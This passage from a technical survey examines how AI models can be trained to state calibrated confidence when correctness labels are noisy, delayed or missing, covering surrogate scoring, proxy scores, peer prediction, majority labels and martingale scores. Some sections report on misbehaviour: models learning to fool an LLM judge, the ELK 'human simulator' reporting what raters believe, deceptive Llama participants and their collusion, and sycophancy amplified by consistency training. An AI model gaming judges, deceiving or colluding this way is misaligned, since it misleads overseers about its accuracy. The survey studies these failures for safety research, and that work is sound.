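of them. The Brier reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the labels, so the model learns to state 0.575 instead of 0.50. More generally, if the judge passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of right ones, an answer with a chance p of being right ends up with a confidence of

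a + (1 − a − b)p,

which here is 0.20 + 0.75p:

| True chance of being right | Confidence the model learns |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | 0.575 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The model becomes overconfident below 0.8 and underconfident above it.

A plain correctness reward works better with this judge. A right answer earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.20, so right answers still earn 0.75 more, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges' errors, explains that GRPO removes the constant a when it subtracts the group's average, which leaves a signal scaled by 1 − a − b. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a noisy judge mostly slows training as long as this factor is above zero. If it is zero or negative, more computation won't help and may make the model worse.

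Stated confidence isn't protected in this way, because subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change which confidence gets the highest expected reward. Even with unlimited training, the model would still output 0.575.

Researchers disagree about how much noise a correctness reward can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found little loss in most settings with up to 30% of the labels corrupted, and Qwen models tolerated 70% on maths and science. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe level. Neither result establishes what would happen to calibration. If 30% of a judge's verdicts are flipped at random, a Brier reward trains the model to report 0.68 confidence in an answer that has a 95% chance of being right, even if accuracy hardly suffers.

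Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false passes, unlike random ones, had effects ranging from a plateau below the best performance to collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not on their overall rate. A model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Under RLCR, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right would pass this judge 65% of the time and earn 0.65² = 0.42 on average. A wrong answer that always fools the judge earns 1 if the model states a confidence of 1. A single token can fool a language-model judge, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes.

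### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows a and b, there is a way to undo their effect on average. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapt a method for training classifiers on noisy labels. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the scores for a stated confidence of q when the answer really is right or wrong. The surrogate score is

judge passes: [(1 − a)S(q, 1) − b S(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)
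judge fails: [(1 − b)S(q, 0) − a S(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

With the judge above and a stated confidence of 0.6, the negative Brier score should be −0.16 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one. The surrogate gives −0.147 for a pass and −0.413 for a fail. A right answer passes 95% of the time, so its average score is 0.95 × (−0.147) + 0.05 × (−0.413) = −0.16. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its average score is −0.36. The same formulas correct the whole RLCR reward, because it also has one value for a right answer and another for a wrong one.

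The price is again more noise. The surrogate score's variance is

v(1 − v) · [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]² / (1 − a − b)²,

where v is the share of answers that the judge passes. (The formula printed in the paper is twice as large, apparently by mistake.) For answers with an even chance of being right, this judge makes the score's variance about 1.7 times as large as with perfect labels. A judge that gets 40% of both kinds wrong makes it 25 times as large.

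A developer can estimate a and b by having experts recheck a random sample of the judge's verdicts. With 200 wrong answers in the sample, the estimate of a would have a standard error of about 0.03. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that this kind of estimation is poorly suited to reinforcement learning because wrong reference answers can take any form instead of falling into a few classes. The objection is weaker here because each verdict is either a pass or a fail.

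More seriously, the correction requires that the judge's error rates not depend on anything the model can see. Suppose the judge passes 40% of wrong long answers and no wrong short ones, or 20% of wrong answers overall if the two kinds are equally common. When answers have a 50% chance of being right, a reward corrected for the 20% average teaches the model to state a confidence of 0.63 after long ones and 0.37 after short ones. The model also gains reward by writing longer answers, which raises the judge's overall error rate above the estimate.

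Liu and colleagues show that we can estimate the error rates from how often the raters agree, without true labels. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and three raters each make errors independently at the rates above. Each rater passes 65% of answers, any given two both pass 55.8%, and all three pass 51.8%. If we know that more than half of the answers are right, only one pair of error rates fits these figures.

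The equations work only if the three raters are independent. If the raters are copies of one judge, they always agree, and the equations give them error rates of zero however often they are wrong.

### Scoring against an early estimate

When the outcome is years away, a developer can score the forecast against someone's current estimate of the probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, call this estimate a proxy. Their score is 1 − (q − r)², where q is the forecast and r is the proxy. If the proxy has an average value of m, the expected penalty is

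(q − m)² + the variance of r,

so the best report is m. Honesty is best exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that m equals the event's true probability. Individual proxies can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the average of the forecasts from each question's first week, pushed away from 0.5 because averages tend to be too close to it. An average of 0.7, for example, became 0.84. They then used the proxy to decide which of two forecasters was better. They estimate that with 30 questions this choice was right 73% of the time, compared with 82% when using real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes, presumably because it is less noisy than a 0 or 1.

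Training a forecaster requires a better proxy than ranking forecasters does. A model trained on this reward learns to predict the crowd's adjusted average, even when it has better information. If the crowd is at 0.5 and the model has good evidence for 0.9, reporting 0.9 earns it a penalty of 0.16. The proxy may be unbiased over all questions, but it is biased on those where the model has information that the crowd lacks. Liu and Chen (2018) note in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that their method accepts a biased reference only if the size of the bias is known.

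A judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts is also a proxy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* proposes such judges for proofs and open-ended answers, which no program can check exactly. Of the answers that the judge gives 0.8, about 80% should be right, and this should stay true as the model changes. Even this calibration isn't quite enough for training stated confidence. Suppose the judge gives 0.8 to both plain answers, which are right 95% of the time, and polished answers, which are right 65% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated, but the model learns to state 0.8 for both.

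### Questions that nobody can check

Many developers train only on questions that are easy to mark. For example, Damani and colleagues left out maths problems without numerical answers, and Han and colleagues left out forecasting questions with no retrievable outcome. These choices are sensible, but they affect what the model's confidence means.

When only some questions have correctness labels, the Brier reward trains the model to state how often its answers to those questions are right. Its stated confidence will also be accurate on the unlabeled questions users ask only if, among answers the model can't tell apart, labeled and unlabeled ones are right equally often. Suppose only problems with numerical answers have labels, and a model's tidy-looking solutions are right 80% of the time on those problems but 50% of the time on proofs. If the model states a confidence of 0.8 for both, the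 training reward won't correct its overconfidence on proofs.

Reweighting can't correct for answers that can never be checked. Dividing each checked answer's score by its chance of being checked works even if that chance is 1%, but not if it is zero. If 30% of a model's answers are uncheckable and 80% of the rest are right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

The usual evidence comes from transfer tests, which train a model on one dataset and measure its calibration on others. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on that one and three more. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on unfamiliar datasets as on HotpotQA, which is a good reason not to trust its confidence on a new subject. Passing a transfer test is weaker evidence than failing one, because every test question has a known answer. A model could pass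 on a dozen subjects and still be badly overconfident on questions that nobody knows how to mark.

Developers could run a stricter test by hiding the labels that were hardest to get, training on the rest, and measuring how the model does on the hidden ones. They could also pay experts to check the model's answers to a random sample of users' questions. About 400 checks would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy on users' questions to within five percentage points. Neither test helps if the experts can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

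### Predicting the rater instead of the truth

If all the raters make the same mistake, the scoring rule still rewards honest probabilities, but the model learns to give the probability that the raters will approve an answer rather than the probability that the answer is correct.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal predictions could include the theft, although anyone looking at the screen would say the diamond was safe. The developers want to train a "reporter" to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but their only labels are people's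 judgments.

Two different reporters would fit those labels. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has predicted, and a "human simulator" reports what a person looking at the screen would believe. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so a Brier reward scores them equally on those cases. If the training data includes a theft that 98% of raters would miss, the human simulator gets the better reward. Reporting a 2% chance that the diamond is there gets an average penalty of 0.94, while reporting 98% gets 0.02. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all look at the same screen.

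The report considers several remedies, such as favouring simpler or faster reporters, or giving the raters AI assistance, and describes a hypothetical way each could fail. Favouring simpler reporters, for instance, might select the human simulator, because imitating a person could be easier than translating the concepts of a very unfamiliar system. The goal was a method that would work even in the worst case, but real models may be easier to deal with.

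Some experiments support that reply. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and the strong models usually became more accurate than their supervisors. GPT-4 improved further on language tasks when an extra term in the loss favoured its own confident answers over contradictory labels. A Brier reward instead penalises confident disagreement with a label, even if the label is wrong.

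In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier applied to the models' activations could often still find the right answer. It recovered 89% of the AUROC lost to these errors, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. But the researchers had planted the errors in models that had also learned to answer correctly when the name was absent. A model trained from the start on its raters' shared mistakes might not represent the right answer in a way that a simple classifier could find.

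## Rewards that use no correctness labels, 2004 to 2026

If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, a developer can still compare it with other answers from the same model or different ones. But this weakens the guarantee of a proper scoring rule. With correctness labels, a model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its honest probability, whatever others report. If the score depends on others' reports, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too.

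Economists first studied such rewards for surveys and product reviews. Drazen Prelec proposed the "Bayesian truth serum" in 2004. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced "peer prediction", which is easier to follow because it works with two people.

### Predicting another person's report

Suppose Ann and Bob have tried the same product, which is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product pleases 85% of its users and a poor one 45%. If Ann liked it, it is probably good, and there is a 71% chance that Bob liked it too. If she disliked it, the chance that Bob liked it is 54%.

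Ann reports only "liked" or "disliked". The website that collects the reviews turns her report into a forecast of Bob's report, and applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. Miller and colleagues use these numbers with the logarithmic score. With the Brier score, Ann's penalties are:

| Ann's report | Forecast that Bob reports "liked" | Penalty if he does | Penalty if he reports "disliked" |
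| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Liked" | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| "Disliked" | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

If Bob is honest, Ann's expected penalty is lower when she is honest too. If she disliked the product, it is 0.249 for saying so and 0.280 for claiming she liked it. If she liked it, it is 0.205 for saying so and 0.236 for claiming she disliked it. The website has calculated in advance what each opinion implies about Bob, so an honest report gives her the forecast she would make herself. The same is true for Bob, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

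Simply paying Ann to agree with Bob wouldn't work. Even if she disliked the product, she would say "liked" because she would think Bob probably liked it.

But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If Bob says "liked" whatever he thinks, Ann's penalty is 0.08 for "liked" and 0.22 for "disliked", so she should always say "liked" too. Both then get a penalty of 0.08 without needing to try the product, compared with an average of 0.22 if they are honest.

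*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that honesty typically isn't the equilibrium that pays the most in peer prediction. For questions with two possible reports, the paper gives a modified scheme in which honesty does pay the most. It also describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers were honest more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The workers knew the payments but hadn't been told that honesty was an equilibrium, so a better explanation might have made them honest more often.

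### Prelec's truth serum

Peer prediction requires the website to know how people's opinions are related, which it might estimate from past reviews. Prelec's method avoids this by asking everyone for a prediction as well as an opinion. Each person gives their own answer and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The estimate earns a logarithmic score, and the opinion earns

log (actual share giving this answer / average predicted share),

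where the average is a geometric mean. An opinion therefore earns more if it is more common than people expected.

If the product is poor, 45% of users like it, but the average prediction is about 61%. "Liked" then earns −0.30 and "disliked" earns +0.38. Ann doesn't know whether the product is poor, but if she disliked it, she expects to earn 0.15 for answering "disliked" and −0.19 for answering "liked". The honest answer has the higher expected reward because her own bad experience is evidence that bad experiences are more common than other people think.

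Kong and colleagues note that the guarantee requires infinitely many people, and that other equilibria may yield rewards as high as honest reporting does. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many later mechanisms and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### When the peers share a shortcut

Honest people can also agree on something other than what the question asks for. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this may still say Florida if the reward depends on what others say.

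Their other example is essay grading. A grader judges an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing style 90% of the time and its length every time. Two graders agree 58% of the time if both judge quality, 82% of the time if both judge only style, and always if both judge only length. The expected Brier penalties for predicting the other grader are 0.24, 0.15 and 0, so the graders earn the most by judging only length.

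Language models probably share many such shortcuts, because they learn from similar text. Peer prediction would then reward them for their common mistakes.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models in a paper presented at ICLR. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, and each pair of answers is used as follows:

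1. One participant is the "source", whose answer receives the score. Another is the "target".
2. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer.
3. The expert estimates it again after seeing the source's answer.
4. The source earns log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. Participants take turns as source and target, and the program adds up their scores. The method is designed for long answers that include the model's reasoning, so the expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show how the target tends to write.

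Subtracting the expert's initial estimate removes the reward for empty agreement. If Ann and Bob always say "liked", Ann's report gives no new information about Bob's, so she scores 0. If both are honest, she scores about 0.015 on average. They would score just as well if both reported the opposite of what they think and the expert knew it, because the score measures how much information one report gives about the other, and swapping the two words everywhere doesn't change that.

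### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects for training, and used the reference answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters and no special training for the task.

They first made Llama less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they used direct preference optimization (DPO), as in *LoVeC*, on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training. It also worked better than choosing the pairs by asking a model, even one with 7 billion parameters, to rate each answer from 1 to 10.

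The same training barely changed the ordinary Llama model's accuracy. The method seems to have restored answers that the model could already give, which is much easier than correcting genuine mistakes. It also trained only the answers, and its score gives no probability that an answer is right, so a model trained this way would still need a separate method to calibrate its stated confidence.

### Why a smaller expert can work better

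Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert depends on the source. A strong expert can work out the answer itself, so the source's answer hardly changes its forecast. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one harms it more.

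The advantage didn't hold for every pair of models. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered a question, one honestly and one deceptively, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score 80% of the time. The rate was 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Spotting deception is also different from spotting errors. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

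| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency-based score | Direct judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. The best correlation between score and correctness was 0.19, which is weak. The researchers attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but this can't fully explain them. If half the answers were right, a score with a bell-shaped distribution that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a correlation of about 0.8.

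### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any participant more. Their theorem has several conditions:

- All participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related.
- The experts update those beliefs correctly and report them honestly. Paying them by the logarithmic score would encourage this, but the experiments simply used existing models.
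- Participants don't collude. The proof considers what happens if one of them changes strategy while the others remain honest.

A second theorem allows different starting beliefs if there are many participants and experts from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that lying can raise a participant's average score by only a small amount. For a question with four options, if the two bounds on how much beliefs vary add up to 1, it takes about 720 participants and 720 experts to limit that gain to 0.1 with 95% probability. The training experiment had four participants and one expert.

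Collusion is also a realistic concern. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

In this theory, honesty means reporting one's own answer, even if it is wrong. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues use a problem from the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance test, as an example. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and the question is how many times it turns. The obvious answer is 3, which even the test's writers believed, but the right answer is 4.

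The intuition behind the method is that someone who knows this can predict that others will say 3, while those who say 3 are unlikely to predict 4. But the score rewards an answer of 4 only if seeing it helps the expert predict the other participants' answers. A participant gets no reward for revealing information that no other participant has. The slides suggest using a large and diverse group to reduce both this problem and collusion, but describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

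### Using the majority answer as a label

A developer with only one model can sample several answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. This works well if right answers match and wrong ones vary. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, training with the Brier reward makes it more confident in that mistake.

Suppose a model answers 3 to the circle problem in nine samples out of ten and 4 in the other, always with a stated confidence of 0.6:

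| Answer | Samples | Label from the majority | True label | Best confidence under majority labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before training, the average Brier score is 0.18 against the majority labels and 0.34 against the true ones. If training works perfectly and the model keeps giving both answers, the score against the majority labels falls to 0, while the score against the true labels rises to 1, the worst possible. Anyone without the true labels would think training had completely succeeded.

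With the RLCR reward, the model would also stop giving the right answer. Answering 3 with a confidence of 1 earns 1, while answering 4 earns at most 0. The model could earn the maximum on every question by always giving the same answer with complete confidence, even if it answered 3 to all of them. This is the same problem as when Ann and Bob both say "liked".

A less extreme label helps only a little. If the label is whether one other random sample agrees, the best confidence in 3 is about 0.9 instead of 1. The model then learns how consistent its answer is rather than how likely it is to be right.

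Majority labels also cause overconfidence when the majority is usually right. If the majority answer is right on 80% of questions and the model can recognise its own most common answer, the reward teaches the model to state a confidence of 1 for that answer every time. With true labels, the model would learn to state 0.8, or to state higher confidence for answers that are more likely to be right. Yu and colleagues also reward agreement among samples, but they keep the correctness labels, so samples that agree on a wrong answer lose reward.

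### Consistency across related questions

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models on relations between their responses, which can involve more than repeated answers to one question. For example, a model's factual answers shouldn't change because a user reveals an opinion, and a model that accepts a statement should reject anything that contradicts it. A program or another model can check many such relations without knowing which answers are true.

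Pres and colleagues use calibration as one of their case studies. The model estimates its probability of answering a question correctly, then answers it several times, and a proper scoring rule compares the estimate with the share of correct answers. They acknowledge that the model can't compute this share itself, because marking the answers requires "some external source of ground truth". The concession is significant because Damani and Puri, who led the work on RLCR, are among the paper's authors.

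They also warn of degenerate solutions, such as a model that avoids contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful. They recommend training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives, or only as a later refinement that keeps the model close to its original behavior. A model may also become consistent in its bad behavior. They cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, in models built to study such flaws.

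Consistency does give one firm guarantee about Brier scores. Earlier, a model gave "French" a probability of 0.6, "Italian" 0.5 and "American" 0.3, although at most one could be right. The closest consistent set of probabilities comes from subtracting 0.133 from each, which makes them add up to 1. The sum of the three squared errors then falls whichever answer is right:

| Right answer | Original probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
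| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| American | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| None of these | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in space. The consistent points form a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and the Brier score is the squared distance to the corner that turns out to be true. Moving from a point outside the shape to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every corner, so it lowers the Brier score whatever the outcome.

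The correction can't determine whether the probability of "French" should be 0.47 or 0.05, because either value can belong to a consistent set of probabilities. A model can also assign a probability of 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to every other answer and still be consistent.

### The Martingale score

A different test is based on how a model revises its probability estimates. If we expect more thought to raise our estimate from 0.6 to 0.7, we should already say 0.7. A rational estimate can go up or down as new evidence arrives, but its average change should be zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

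*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The model states a probability b₀ early on and another, b₁, after further reasoning or new evidence. Over many questions, one then fits the line

b₁ − b₀ = α + βb₀.

The score is the slope β, which can be computed without correctness labels. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model becomes more confident in what it already believed. If claims that start at 0.7 end at 0.8 on average, and claims that start at 0.3 end at 0.2, the slope is 0.5.

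The slope misses several kinds of error:

- **Refusing to update.** If the model never changes its probabilities, the slope is zero, however wrong they are.
- **A constant drift.** If reasoning always adds 0.1, the change is perfectly predictable, but it appears in α instead of β.
- **Noise in the first estimate.** A b₀ that is too high by chance will tend to fall back later, which lowers the slope and can hide real entrenchment.

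A slope near zero would therefore be too easy for a model to achieve if training rewarded it. The score is more useful for identifying models whose long reasoning mostly makes them more confident in their first guess.

### Checking the substitutes

A developer can compute all of these measures without correctness labels, but needs some to find out whether they improve calibration:

| Substitute | What it can detect | What it misses | Labels for a basic check |
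| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer prediction | Answers that hide or distort what other models know | Shared mistakes, collusion and knowledge that only one model has | 100 to 1,600 |
| Majority answer | Unusual answers and questions on which the model is inconsistent | Mistakes the model makes repeatedly | About 500 |
| Consistency across questions | Contradictions and impossible sets of probabilities | Beliefs that fit together but are false | About 400 |
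| Martingale score | Reasoning that predictably reinforces the starting belief | Errors that reasoning leaves unchanged | About 400 |

Peer prediction can be checked by testing whether right answers get higher scores. For a correlation between correctness and score to be two standard errors from zero, this takes at least roughly 100 labelled answers if the correlation is 0.2, and 1,600 if it is 0.05. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small labelled set and choosing the best. This seems essential, since some of their experts favored wrong answers.

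For majority answers, a developer could sort questions into five levels of agreement and label 100 answers at each level, which would measure accuracy per level to within about ten percentage points. The developer could then train the model to state the measured accuracy as its confidence instead of 1. For the last two rows, the figure is the same as for checking a model's accuracy on users' questions.

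A developer would have to check separately in each subject whether peer-prediction scores rise with accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across groups of questions, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Someone who tested the method only on mathematics would not have learned that higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy in general knowledge.
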